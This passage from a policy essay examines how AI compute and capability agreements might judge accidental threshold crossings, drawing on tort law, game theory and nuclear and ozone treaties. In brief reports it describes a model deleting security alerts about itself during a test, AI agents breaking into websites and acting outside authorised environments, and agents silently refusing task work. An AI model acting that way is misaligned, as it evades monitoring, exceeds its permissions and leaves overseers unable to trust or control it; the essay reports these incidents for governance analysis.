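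The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered a similar problem in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States Sponsoring Persons and Entities with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). States that sponsor private mining of the deep seabed must "ensure" that the miners follow the rules. The Chamber decided that this requires states to make the best possible effort, not to guarantee compliance in every case. It also said that riskier activities require more care and that the standard can rise as knowledge improves. Under a similar standard for AI, inspections that were adequate in 2024 could be negligent in 2026.

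### Tests for a training run

Anyone judging a crossing can start with the developer's forecast of how likely it was. A company that recorded a 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and then crossed it, may have been unlucky. If it makes the same forecast for ten runs and four of them cross, bad luck is a poor explanation, because if the forecasts were accurate, the chance of four or more crossings would be about one in a thousand. A missing forecast should count against the developer, since otherwise a company could strengthen its defence by not making one.

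The next evidence is the testing record, which shows whether the developer tested on time and used the elicitation methods available at the time. It also shows who decided to postpone or drop a test and what that person already knew. A test that a manager cancelled after seeing an early result suggests deliberate breach much more strongly than one that ran three days late because staff were improving it.

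The safety margin gives a rough check on the developer's account. If a company tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and its last test correctly showed that the model was below the threshold, the model should be at most four times past the threshold at the next test. A larger overshoot means that the earlier test missed something, somebody found a much better way to elicit the ability, or the company did not test when it said it did.

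Computer logs and messages from the days after discovery show when testers first saw the result, when managers heard of it, and when the company restricted access to the weights. An inspector can compare these times with the dates when training stopped and the company notified the authorities.

### What conduct after discovery reveals

Both honest and dishonest developers can cross a threshold, so the crossing alone is weak evidence of intent. Once a developer knows about it, however, it has to choose between the rule and its own advantage. Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change an observer's mind:

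new odds of cheating = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the developer is cheating ÷ chance if it is honest)

A developer's response to crossing a safety threshold can be much better evidence of whether it is cheating than the crossing itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that one developer in ten is cheating, and that cheats cross the threshold in 60 per cent of their runs and honest developers in 20 per cent. A crossing then raises the probability of cheating from 10 to 25 per cent. Suppose also that after a crossing, 90 per cent of honest developers promptly stop and report it, but only 20 per cent of cheats do. If the developer stays silent, the probability of cheating rises to 73 per cent. If it reports promptly, the probability falls to 7 per cent.

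A developer can train past the limit on purpose, report the breach promptly as an accident, cooperate fully and keep the model. If 80 per cent of developers that cheat do this, a prompt report lowers the probability that the breach was deliberate only from 25 to 23 per cent. A developer that keeps what it gained gives up little by behaving well, so observers learn little from its good behaviour.

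The best response is to remove the developer's gain from crossing the threshold, whatever its motive. If a run costs $500 million and the resulting model is worth $5 billion, a staged accident pays only if the developer keeps more than a tenth of that value. Sealing the weights until the required safeguards are ready removes much of the head start that a developer would cheat to get. An honest developer eventually gets its model back, so it loses less than it would if the weights were deleted.

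This does not remove every advantage. Staff will remember which data and methods worked, and the company may already have trained smaller models on the sealed model's outputs. A rule would have to cover those smaller models. Staged accidents also become easier to recognise when a company repeats them, because each new claim of surprise is harder to believe.

A developer can be completely honest about a crossing that a competent team would have prevented, so good conduct after discovery does not show that the developer was careful beforehand. Evidence from before the crossing therefore matters most for judging negligence, and evidence from afterwards matters most for judging defection.

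### Five invented cases

Suppose a company has promised not to train a model past a certain level of hacking ability until an inspector has approved its security. Before a run, it estimates a 5 per cent chance of crossing that level. It tests the model every two weeks, using fine-tuning and good tools, and keeps a reasonable margin. The model improves abruptly between two tests, and the second test reveals the crossing. Within two days, the company has stopped the run, secured the weights and told the inspector. The other four cases each change one fact.

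| The fact that changes | Degree of fault |
|---|---|
| None | Blameless accident |
| The testers skip a $200,000 round of fine-tuning that would have given a month's warning | Negligence |
| The forecast is 40 per cent, and managers start the run anyway | Recklessness |
| A checkpoint does alarmingly well in an informal trial, so a manager cancels the next test | Wilful blindness |
| The company trains for three more weeks after the test, to beat a rival, before telling anyone | Defection |

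A company that crosses the threshold through no fault of its own has still breached its promise, because it promised a result. Skipping the fine-tuning test was negligent under the Hand formula if a month's warning would have reduced the chance of a $100 billion disaster by even one in 100,000. That reduction is worth $1 million, five times the cost of the test.

The 40 per cent forecast would be harmless if the inspector had already approved the company's security. Starting the run is reckless because the managers knew they were likely to cross the threshold and were not ready for it. The cancelled test is harder to judge because a manager can always claim the staff were too busy to run it. Evidence that the manager had seen the informal result would matter more than arguments about the testing budget.

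In the last case, the company crossed the threshold by accident, but its deliberate breach began when it read the result and carried on. Its careful testing before then should not reduce the penalty for the three weeks that followed.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Real disputes are messier, partly because the two sides may disagree about what the rule requires. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

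OpenAI had expected to cross the threshold. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025), it placed an earlier model below High but expected abilities to keep rising rapidly. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's marks on all three of its main hacking tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI was not certain that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it released the model with the misuse safeguards required for a High model.

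The complaint concerned a different safeguard, which protects against harm by the model itself. A table in OpenAI's framework describes each risk in one column and lists the required safeguards in another. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The risk column, however, describes how such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

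OpenAI argued that the safeguard is necessary only when a model has both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and explained its intended meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, given that a less advanced predecessor had already led public rankings for autonomous work.

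The critics' reading fits the text better, because a condition that appears only in the description of a risk does not naturally limit an unconditional requirement in the next column. OpenAI's reading makes some sense given the rule's purpose, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to sabotage the company. A separate table in the framework also gives that reading some support, because it links a report on misalignment safeguards to long-range autonomy.

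Even on OpenAI's reading, its evidence was weak. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also describes the model's results in the simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise on evading defences, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts about itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

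OpenAI also treated two similar doubts differently. It could not rule out High cyber ability, so it assumed that the model had it. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but it concluded from substitute tests and its experts' judgement that the model lacked it. The second conclusion spared OpenAI a demanding requirement that it was not ready to meet. According to the system card, the company's internal monitoring checked the model's activity only after the fact, and so would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

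OpenAI published its interpretation and the weaknesses in its evidence on the day of the release, so none of this looks like defection. Negligence is easier to argue, because the framework was almost ten months old and OpenAI could easily have reread it before a crossing it expected. The case for recklessness depends on when OpenAI noticed the problem. The system card says only that OpenAI "recently realized" that the wording could suggest a broader duty. If it realized this before large-scale internal use began, it knowingly risked a breach by choosing the reading that suited it.

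After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the safeguard, Fortune (2026) reported. The break-in shows why the safeguard matters, but it does not prove that OpenAI was negligent in February. That depends on what a careful developer would have known then. The same choice is harder to excuse from July onwards.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Senate Bill 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework and does not require proof of intent, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant but might never need to decide whether the company acted in good faith.

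### Anthropic's record of its own lapses

Anthropic has published more about its own failures than most developers. Besides the late tests and weak elicitation it admitted in October 2024, it disclosed that it had replaced the tasks its policy specified for measuring autonomy without first updating the policy. In one field, it had also relied on rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish the sixfold margin it had promised.

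These lapses seem minor, and Anthropic judged that they posed little risk. The replacement tasks were probably better than the originals. But two of the remedies loosened the rules by lengthening the interval between tests and dropping the fixed margin. A developer that relaxes a rule after breaking it may have learned that the rule was bad or found it inconvenient.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a much more serious lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms contractors used to rate and test models. The lapse lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the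 blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem.

This was a breach in substance, because Anthropic had decided that these models needed the filters and then ran them without any. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone intended it, but it was probably negligent. Anthropic could have tested every route into its models once a week with a harmless prompt that the filters should block, and it would have found the gap within days. At a cost of $100,000 a year, such checks would be worth doing if they reduced the probability of $100 billion in harm by one in a million. Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the companies that employ its contractors, for instance as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make the model misbehave.

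Anthropic's conduct after discovery was mostly good. It used Claude to search every message people sent during the period, and Claude marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic then raised its published February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", and warned that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely.

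The search was less thorough where Anthropic had most reason to worry. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, and a malicious red-teamer had written just one of the 378, the sample had only about an 8 per cent chance of including it. Anthropic fixed the gap in April but did not describe it publicly until August. That delay would be too long under a rule that offered leniency only for prompt reports.

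The same report describes other failures. According to a Benzinga article carried by Webull, some of the model's private reasoning leaked into the reward calculation in at least an estimated 2.7 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes for two models. This can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. In another case, Claude agents refused parts of a task, and nobody noticed for three days.

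Mowshowitz, in a commentary also titled *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records. In a September letter, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for or answered his question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year.

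Outsiders have disputed Anthropic's compliance too. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos when...*, argues that the company published its analysis of the Mythos model too late. Its policy requires such an analysis at "public release" but does not define the term, so, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, the developer could choose when its duty began. Anthropic counted from the announcement on 7 April, when it gave access to about 40 more organisations, rather than the earlier date when its launch partners received the model.

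Counting admitted lapses is a poor way to rank developers, because a company with a long list may be careless, or it may be looking harder and reporting more honestly than its rivals. The Next Web found nothing comparable from any of Anthropic's rivals. But Williams and Freund note that the risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's claim that the risk was very low.

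### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer is responsible for a breach or its consequences however careful it was. Many legal systems apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. To establish liability, nobody has to reconstruct what managers believed or estimate a probability that even experts do not know. The rule leaves the developer to weigh the risk, which makes sense because the developer has the best information.

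Strict liability can also reduce how often people do something dangerous, as Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose that a training run would earn its developer $30 million but cause others an expected $50 million in harm, even with every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took those precautions would not be liable, so it could go ahead. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $20 million and would not start the run.

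The argument depends on the developer being able to pay. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), supports strict liability for advanced AI and proposes extra damages when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe. If one in a thousand such accidents would become a $1 trillion disaster, charging the developer $1 billion for each accident makes it pay the full expected cost before the disaster happens. But a court would still have to estimate that unknown probability to set the damages.

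Strict rules also leave less room for excuses. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite or otherwise ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in an apparently harmless way. He wants them to honour the threshold even when they think a crossing should not count, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons to discount one. The two disputes over undefined terms support his view. A regulator that had to prove bad faith would probably have lost both, although clearer rules could have prevented them without anyone investigating motive.

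The main objection to a heavy penalty for every crossing is that it makes developers even less willing to test and report. It also treats the company that stopped within two days like the one that trained in secret for three weeks, so a company that has already crossed by accident has less reason to stop. Strict liability for actual harm is easier to defend than a strict fine for a harmless crossing, because harm is harder to hide than a crossing and somebody has to bear its cost.

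An agreement can separate the duty to repair a breach from the punishment for it. Every developer that crosses the threshold without the required protection would have to stop the affected work, secure the weights, pay for any damage and give up its head start, whether or not it was at fault. Fines and exclusion from the agreement's benefits would depend on fault and rise steeply for recklessness, wilful blindness and defection. Similarly, under the International Law Commission's articles, a state that commits a wrongful act must end it and make reparation even if it never intended to break the rule.

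## How treaties have handled unintended breaches

An accidental breach can destroy an agreement between rivals even if nobody is to blame. A party that sees the breach may not know whether it was deliberate. If it responds by breaking the limit too, the other side has a reason to retaliate. Game theorists have worked out which responses stop this from escalating, and a few treaties have tried something similar.

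### Cooperation when parties make mistakes

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two parties does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual compliance to mutual breach. With invented payoffs:

| | B complies | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3 for each | 0 for A, 5 for B |
| A breaks the limit | 5 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

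If the parties play only once, each has reason to break the limit. If they play repeatedly, each can make its compliance depend on the other's. The harshest way to do this is to end cooperation for good after any breach. This is a strong deterrent, but it cannot survive mistakes. Suppose each party slips by accident in 5 per cent of rounds. Both get through a round without a slip about 90 per cent of the time (0.95²), so the average time until the first slip is:

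1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10 rounds

Reducing accidents to 1 per cent of rounds would extend this only to about 50.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy, in which a player complies in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous for winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which players made no mistakes. If two players both use tit-for-tat, a single accidental breach leads them to take turns retaliating. A "contrite" version avoids this by having the player who slipped accept one round of retaliation without responding in kind.

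| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat: A | complies | breaks by accident | complies | breaks | complies |
| Tit-for-tat: B | complies | complies | breaks | complies | breaks |
| Contrite: A | complies | breaks by accident | complies | complies | complies |
| Contrite: B | complies | complies | breaks | complies | complies |

During the feud each player averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The feud gets worse if the player whose turn it is to comply breaches by accident. Both then break the limit in the same round, and each copies the other's breach for ever. With accidents in 5 per cent of rounds, this happens after about 20 rounds of feuding on average.

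A "generous" player ignores some breaches at random. If both players forgive one breach in four, an accident leads to three more breaches on average before the retaliation ends. A player who breaches deliberately gains 2 points, then loses 3 if the other player retaliates in the next round. If players forgave more than a third of breaches, the expected loss would fall below 2 points, and a player would gain by cheating occasionally.

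*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared these remedies using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to mistakes, but against players that had adapted, contrition restored cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation.

Predictable forgiveness is easier to abuse. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes "tit-for-two-tats", in which a player retaliates only after two breaches in a row, as open to exploitation. An opponent can breach every second round without facing retaliation, and averages 4 points a round. A treaty that excuses a fixed number of accidents a year has the same weakness, unless someone checks that they are accidents.

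Contrition has a different weakness, because both sides must agree on who made the mistake. *Don't Look Back in Anger* considers rivals with conflicting accounts of their history. Each believes the other owes it an apology, so neither will accept punishment without retaliating.

Sometimes a party cannot see what the other did. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to limit production. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, so a low price could mean that somebody cheated or just that customers bought less. When the price falls very low, the firms punish each other by competing freely for a fixed period, then return to the agreement. Nobody in the model cheats, so every punishment falls on innocent firms. But the firms still have to carry out the punishments, because otherwise cheating would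 be profitable.

Suppose an alarm sounds in 5 per cent of rounds when everyone complies and in 40 per cent when somebody cheats. If each alarm suspends cooperation for four rounds, cheating once loses the cheater up to (0.40 − 0.05) × 4 = 1.4 rounds of cooperation on average. That is enough to deter cheating if it gains less than about one round's worth of cooperation. However, honest parties would spend a sixth of their time in suspension. Better monitoring would reduce that time as well as make cheating harder, because the alarm would be more accurate.

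### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The closest precedent for an accidental crossing is a treaty on nuclear tests. In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to ban underground tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Edward Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that even the weapons' designers could not predict or measure a yield exactly. A country could therefore aim below the limit and still exceed it.

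The Soviet side was the first to suggest an understanding about "mistakes", in the spring of 1974, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. The two sides settled the terms over the next two years. Both would make every effort to comply, but one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be "a cause for concern", and either side could ask for consultations about them. American officials later called this understanding the "whoops" clause.

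The two governments never decided how large a breach could be and still count as slight. Fred Iklé, who ran the US arms control agency, learned of the understanding more than a year after the American ambassador had agreed to it orally in Moscow. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* (1976), he called it "too loose" and asked for tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them. He did not get his way. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told the ambassador not to commit the United States to any particular size of breach. The United States would instead review each breach to make sure it was not part of "a general attempt" to exceed the limit.

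This review was the clause's main protection against abuse, because genuine accidents should not keep happening in the same direction. Computer scientists later used similar reasoning in a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma with errors. *Maintaining cooperation in noisy environments* (2006) describes how the program learns its opponent's usual behavior and, when that behavior changes, waits a few moves to see whether the change persists before treating it as deliberate.

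Scowcroft's memorandum also confirmed that the United States would design tests with yields up to 150 kilotons, leaving no safety margin. If a test is as likely to come out above its planned yield as below it, half the tests planned for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed the limit. A country that planned about four such tests a year would therefore expect to use up its allowance of two breaches. The memorandum called for measures to make excess yields less likely, but planning for a lower yield would have been more reliable.

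### The dispute over Soviet yields

The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. Doubts first arose over two Soviet explosions, on 4 and 29 July, that appeared to exceed it. In another memorandum, Scowcroft warned Ford that the yield estimate for the earlier explosion depended on the type of rock. If American analysts had its location wrong by a kilometre or two, it had happened in softer ground and their estimate was wrong. Some of the seismic tapes could take sixty days to arrive.

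On 5 August, before they had a final estimate, the Americans gave the Soviet ambassador a private note, which survives in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 196181 From the Department of State*. In it they mentioned the two tests and confirmed that the United States would observe the limit if the Soviet Union did. Five days later, a Soviet official told an American diplomat over dinner that Moscow would flatly deny having exceeded the limit, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 12672 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

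Exchanges like this continued for years. Roland Timerbaev, the Soviet official at the dinner, had helped negotiate the treaty. He later counted, in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), 13 American and 8 Soviet inquiries between 1976 and 1985. After three large Soviet tests in the summer of 1979, President Carter's staff asked a Soviet diplomat whether his country still meant to keep to the limit, and he said it did. Marcum and Brement told their superior in *Memorandum From John Marcum and Marshall Brement* (1979) that the latest test had probably exceeded the limit, but that other seismic data suggested a considerably smaller explosion.

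Better data could have settled many of these questions. Each side had promised to tell the other the true yields of some past tests and the geology of its test sites, but only once both had ratified the treaty. The US Senate would not ratify it while senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields, and this blocked the exchange.

Seismologists estimate a yield from the strength of the waves that reach distant instruments:

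magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site

The correction matters because hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, while the colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through. American experts had known about such differences since the 1960s. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, which the formula for Nevada put at 300 kilotons.

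In 1977, the scientific panel that advised the US Air Force's monitoring centre accepted that estimates of Soviet yields needed a downward correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. The panel wanted to be sure of not missing a violation. As a result, legal tests could look illegal. If the true correction were a factor of two, for example, applying half of it on the logarithmic scale would make a 150-kiloton test look like one of 212 kilotons.

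Random error added to the confusion. The official uncertainty was a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Even with a perfect correction, half would be above 150. Defence officials told Congress that a test they estimated at 150 kilotons might actually have been 300. But a country that tested at 300 kilotons had less than a 1 in 40 chance of its test being estimated at 150 or below, and the same error could as easily make the test look like 600. A single test over the limit might escape notice, but a long series of them almost certainly would not. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the treaty on that reasoning.

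The Reagan administration took the dispute public in a January 1984 message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984). It called the evidence "ambiguous" and admitted that it had reached no definitive conclusion, but still accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation". Critics such as the Heritage Foundation, in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, complained that the Carter administration had withheld the facts about suspicious tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that the charges against the Soviet Union came from ignoring the geology. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit, according to a document on the FAS website.

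The government was evenly split. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, David Hafemeister recalls the 1987 review, in which he was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable, but the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office did. Reagan sided with the second group. Hafemeister thinks the administration wanted to resist Soviet calls for a complete test ban, and van der Vink and Paine agree. All three favoured further arms control, but the seismology supports their account better than the charge of a violation.

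A joint experiment in August 1988 showed how hard it was to measure a nuclear test's yield, even with both sides present. Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans measure an explosion with a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb, a method that Washington considered more reliable than seismology. According to van der Vink and Paine, the cables gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150, while distant Soviet instruments gave 140. American officials insisted that the test had complied. Timerbaev cites a former Russian minister who put the yield at 180 kilotons, and adds that the Americans asked their guests not to discuss it publicly. The "whoops" clause was meant for an excess of 5 or 10 kilotons, but it was unclear whether it covered 30, because nobody had defined "slight".

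In 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the Soviet tests likely violations, and the two countries agreed on much more intrusive inspections. The treaty entered into force that December. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation but could not establish whether the Soviets had complied fully or had exceeded the limit slightly a few times. Ifft knows of nothing published since the Soviet collapse that settles the question, and he is unsure how often the United States exceeded the limit by accident.

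The agreement survived all this. For 14 years, both countries said they were observing the limit, though neither had ratified the agreement, and they carried out about 500 tests in that time. Private inquiries let each side raise doubts without having to defend a public accusation. But the parties had no agreed method of estimating yields and nobody neutral to apply one, so a change of government in Washington was enough for the same ambiguous evidence to lead to a charge of cheating.

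### Help for countries that report themselves

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a procedure for parties that know they are in breach. A country that cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts" may write to the treaty's secretariat to explain why. A committee of ten member countries then works with that country to find a solution and makes recommendations to all the parties, which can offer money, technology and training, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. The committee can also take up a case after a complaint from another country or a report from the secretariat.

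The procedure's hardest early case came in 1995, when Russia and several of its neighbours said they could not stop producing and using the chemicals by the 1996 deadline. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and their factories could not afford to convert. The committee treated the announcement as a self-report and worked out a timetable with Russia. The parties tied international aid to Russia's progress and to better data, and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the restrictions but accepted the aid. It ended production in 2000, nearly five years late.

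The Russian government expected its breach, so the breach was not a measurement error. The case is still useful for AI because the procedure gave a country struggling to comply something to gain by admitting it. The help came with conditions, and the threat behind them was serious because the Protocol restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside it.

### Reporting failures and non-compliance

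The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors often find that a country has failed to report some material or activity. Such a failure leads to a formal finding of non-compliance only if the agency's board of 35 governments decides that it should. Under the agency's statute, that finding goes to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

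In August 2004, South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000, in one case to 77 per cent, close to weapons grade. They had also separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s, less than one ten-thousandth of the 8 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. The government should have reported both experiments but had not. That November, the IAEA's board expressed serious concern, but it did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council. It cited the small quantities, the country's cooperation and the lack of any sign that the experiments had continued.

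Iran received harsher treatment than South Korea. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Inspections confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. Iran's activities were much larger than South Korea's, and Iran had hidden them for many years.

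The distinction lets the board match its response to the seriousness of a breach, but no written rule defines it. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's inspections, argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009) that the board should have found South Korea in non-compliance too. His objection is strong because South Korea had earlier refused requests to visit its laser laboratories and was an American ally. Without criteria, governments may treat a country leniently as much because it is an ally as because its breach was innocent.

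### Management or enforcement

Legal scholars and political scientists disagree about how much punishment treaties need. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argue that countries usually intend to keep the agreements they sign, and that they fail mostly because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or administrative capacity to comply, or social and economic changes take time. Sanctions do little about these problems, and they are costly and hard to organise. Chayes and Chayes favour "managing" compliance through open reporting, discussion, and technical and financial help.

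In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accept that countries mostly comply with treaties, but suspect that this is because most treaties require little more than countries would have done anyway. They call a treaty "deep" if it requires a large change in behaviour. The deeper a treaty is, the more a country can usually gain by breaking it while others comply, and the larger the punishment has to be to deter cheating.

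In the game from earlier, a party that breaks the limit alone gets a payoff of 5, a gain of 2 points. One round of retaliation takes away 3 points, which is enough to deter it. If the payoff rises to 9, the gain is 6. Two rounds of retaliation would only cancel this out, so the victim needs at least three. A response that deters cheating in a shallow agreement can therefore fail in a deep one, even if the parties are just as honest.

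The test ban restricted the two countries only modestly. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington chose 150 kilotons largely because that limit would interfere little with American weapons. Both sides had almost two years to test larger designs before the limit took effect, and the Americans did so. Ifft notes that the limit did rule out tests that both countries had been carrying out. But American experts told the Senate committee in 1990 that they could think of no reason for the Soviets to exceed it slightly. Small breaches offered so little advantage that tolerating them did little harm.

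The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better test of management, because it required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles. Hafemeister lists six Soviet violations, such as moving missiles on their launchers when the treaty forbade it and leaving some just outside the sites where they were to be destroyed. He attributes most of them to "sloppiness" and disagreements about procedure. The Soviets corrected several after talks in a joint commission, and in one case the parties redrew the site boundaries. This supports Chayes and Chayes, although American inspectors were watching the destruction.

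Another case under the same treaty was harder to resolve through talks. In 1990 the United States learned that 72 missiles of a banned type were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, but Washington concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith. Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly to avoid discussing similar missiles in West Germany. A gap in the treaty's text made it harder to say what the Soviets had done wrong.

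Management seems the right response to a late report or a badly worded rule, while enforcement seems right for a breach that brings a lasting advantage. The argument of Downs and his colleagues is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear tests. A developer that passes a limit by accident may obtain the most capable model in the world, so even a party that did not intend to cheat has a strong reason to keep the model.

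### Why a model differs from an explosion

A nuclear explosion is over in an instant. If a test yields 160 kilotons instead of 150, the designers keep their measurements, but one slightly larger test teaches them little, so the two governments could spend months discussing the breach without it getting worse. A trained model, however, still exists after the accident, and its developer or a thief can keep using and copying it while the governments consult.

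*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor their largest training runs. If inspectors detect a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenges. He also warns that every extra check may reveal secrets, so a state may refuse the access that would clear it of suspicion.

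Waiting for a pattern of breaches also works less well for AI training than for nuclear testing. While the limit applied, the United States carried out about 16 nuclear tests a year and the Soviet Union about 20, so a habit of exceeding it would have shown up fairly soon. An AI developer may do only a few very large runs a year, and a single one could bring most of the benefit of cheating, so an allowance of one or two accidents a year might excuse every run that mattered.

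Inspectors can test a model again with better methods, and a neutral laboratory can check both sides' results, whereas nobody can repeat an explosion to settle a dispute about its yield. Retesting and checking are possible only if the developer keeps the model intact, which is a further reason to seal the weights rather than delete them.

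## How proposed AI agreements would treat a crossing

The negotiators of the nuclear test ban expected accidents and agreed in advance how to discuss them. The main proposals for AI agreements describe limits in detail but include much less about what should happen when a developer crosses one by mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to build superhuman AI, has drafted a complete treaty. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that developers stop together when one of them finds a dangerous ability in a model. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants a shared limit on loss, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has outlined an American law.

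| | MIRI's draft treaty | Coordinated pausing | Pachocki's shared limit | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10^24 training operations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Loss and other measurements | Capability thresholds, and a wait before a new model helps with AI research |
| Could a developer pass it by accident? | Rarely | Easily | Rarely in pre-training | Easily for the thresholds, hardly for the wait |
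| Who decides | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The developer, a shared auditor or a regulator | Not settled | The government |
| What the developer or state must report | Runs above 10^22 operations in advance, and any run over the limit | Failed tests, to the other developers | Not settled | Risk assessments and serious incidents |
| What happens to the model | Training stops until the technical body approves | Related work stops until precautions are ready | Not settled | The government can block training, internal use or release |
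| Penalty | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Public pressure, or whatever a contract or law provides | Not settled | Liability for harm caused by carelessness |

### MIRI's draft treaty

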